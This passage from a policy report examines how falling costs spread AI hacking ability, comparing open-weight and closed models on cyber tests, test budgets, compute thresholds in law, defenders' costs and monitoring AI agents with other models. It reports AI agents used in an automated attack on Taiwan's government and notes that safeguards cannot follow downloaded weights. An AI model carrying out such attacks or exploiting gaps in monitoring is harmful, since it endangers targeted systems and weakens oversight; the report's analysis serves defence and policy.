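Open-weight models have followed closely behind the leaders. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open-weight models from 2026 matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7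 months behind on cyber* found a slightly longer gap for the later GLM-5.3 on a different set of tests.

The newer models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, a 45-fold difference between models released five months apart. But DeepSeek's model did worse on longer jobs. In a simulated attack on a company network, it did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been the strongest model.

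Safeguards weaken at the same time. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban customers, but nobody can do this once people have downloaded an open model's weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

The months between a closed model and its open-weight equivalent give defenders time to prepare, but only if testers recognise the ability when it first appears.

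### Tests at today's spending

A test with a small budget can miss abilities that the same money will soon buy. AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity task, in hours of human work, that leading models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If prices fall 4.5-fold a year, then in two years 50 million tokens will cost about what 2.5 million cost today. An attacker could then reach the 14-hour level on the smaller budget, even if nobody had released a better model.

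To find out what a future user will be able to do, a tester has to spend more than that user will:

**test budget per task = future user's budget × expected fall in price**

To find out what someone could do with $1,000 in two years, a tester would need to spend about $20,000 per task now, or $2 million for a set of 100 tasks. If prices fall thirteenfold a year, the same set would cost about $17 million. Cottier estimated that thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year, and warned that without it, governments and companies would struggle to foresee the effects of abilities that soon become cheap.

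Many useful tests are much cheaper. AISI paid about $85 for a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 on its simulated networks, so cost alone doesn't justify a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI also used the cap because, without it, models succeeded so often that the institute couldn't calculate the length of task at which they start to fail. Harder tasks would solve this, but people have to design them. The institute now tests at several budgets and is looking for ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones.

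Even a test with a generous budget covers only the models that exist today. AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger budget, so a forecast based on an old model's results will be too low.

### Fixed computing thresholds in law

Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. If software improvements cut the training computation needed for a given ability sixfold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations now will need 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model while staying well below the threshold. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so some very capable models may already fall outside the law's threshold.

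The number of models above a fixed compute threshold can still grow, because developers keep increasing the size of their largest training runs. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed one such threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A regulator could therefore have more models to supervise each year while a growing share of models with a given dangerous ability falls outside the law.

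Lowering the threshold every year would keep up with gains in efficiency, but it would also cover many small developers. And a training threshold doesn't account for how much a user spends on running the model. In AISI's tests, that spending made a sevenfold difference to task length. A law could instead apply to any model that shows a specified ability in testing. It would have to set the test budget, or a developer could avoid the law by spending little on the tests.

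Thresholds are still useful as an early warning. The first model to reach a new ability is often a large one, so a rule that covers it gives the authorities some months before cheaper versions appear.

### Defenders and institutions

Lower prices help defenders too. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* compared how well models find one common type of security flaw. GLM-5.3 was about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 and cost 15 cents per real flaw found, compared with $1.04 for Opus. Semgrep, which sells security software, warns that results vary between runs. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Claude Mythos model, is stronger evidence that AI can help defence. Those organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*.

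Defenders have one large advantage, because when a software company fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update is protected. But defenders have to deal with every flaw, since an attacker needs only one that works. Fixing flaws also takes engineers' time. If confirming and repairing each flaw takes $100 worth of that time, cutting the cost of finding it from $1.04 to 15 cents lowers the total by less than 1%.

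The strain showed in October 2026, when companies disclosed a wave of critical flaws. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) cites a report that emergency security teams were overstretched, but sees the extra people and money going into repairs as a sign that the system is working.

Monitoring AI agents with other AI models raises a similar problem. If monitoring costs 10% as much as the agents' work and both prices fall equally, it will still cost 10%, so a company can afford to monitor every agent however many it runs. But suppose the monitor flags one action in 10,000 for people to review. A company whose agents take a million actions a day will have 100 cases a day to review. If lower prices lead it to run 100 times as many agents, it will have 10,000 a day. The company would have to spend some of its savings on a more accurate monitor, or reviewers would stop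 reading the alarms carefully.

Institutions can adapt quickly when the cost is low and one organisation can decide alone. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, although Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough. Hospitals, courts and government offices usually need new rules, contracts and training before they can change how they work, so many of the benefits of cheap AI will lag behind the fall in prices. Attackers don't have to wait for such changes. If a law takes three years to draft and pass, and prices fall 4.5-fold a year, the model use its drafters had in mind will cost about a hundredth as much by the time it takes effect.
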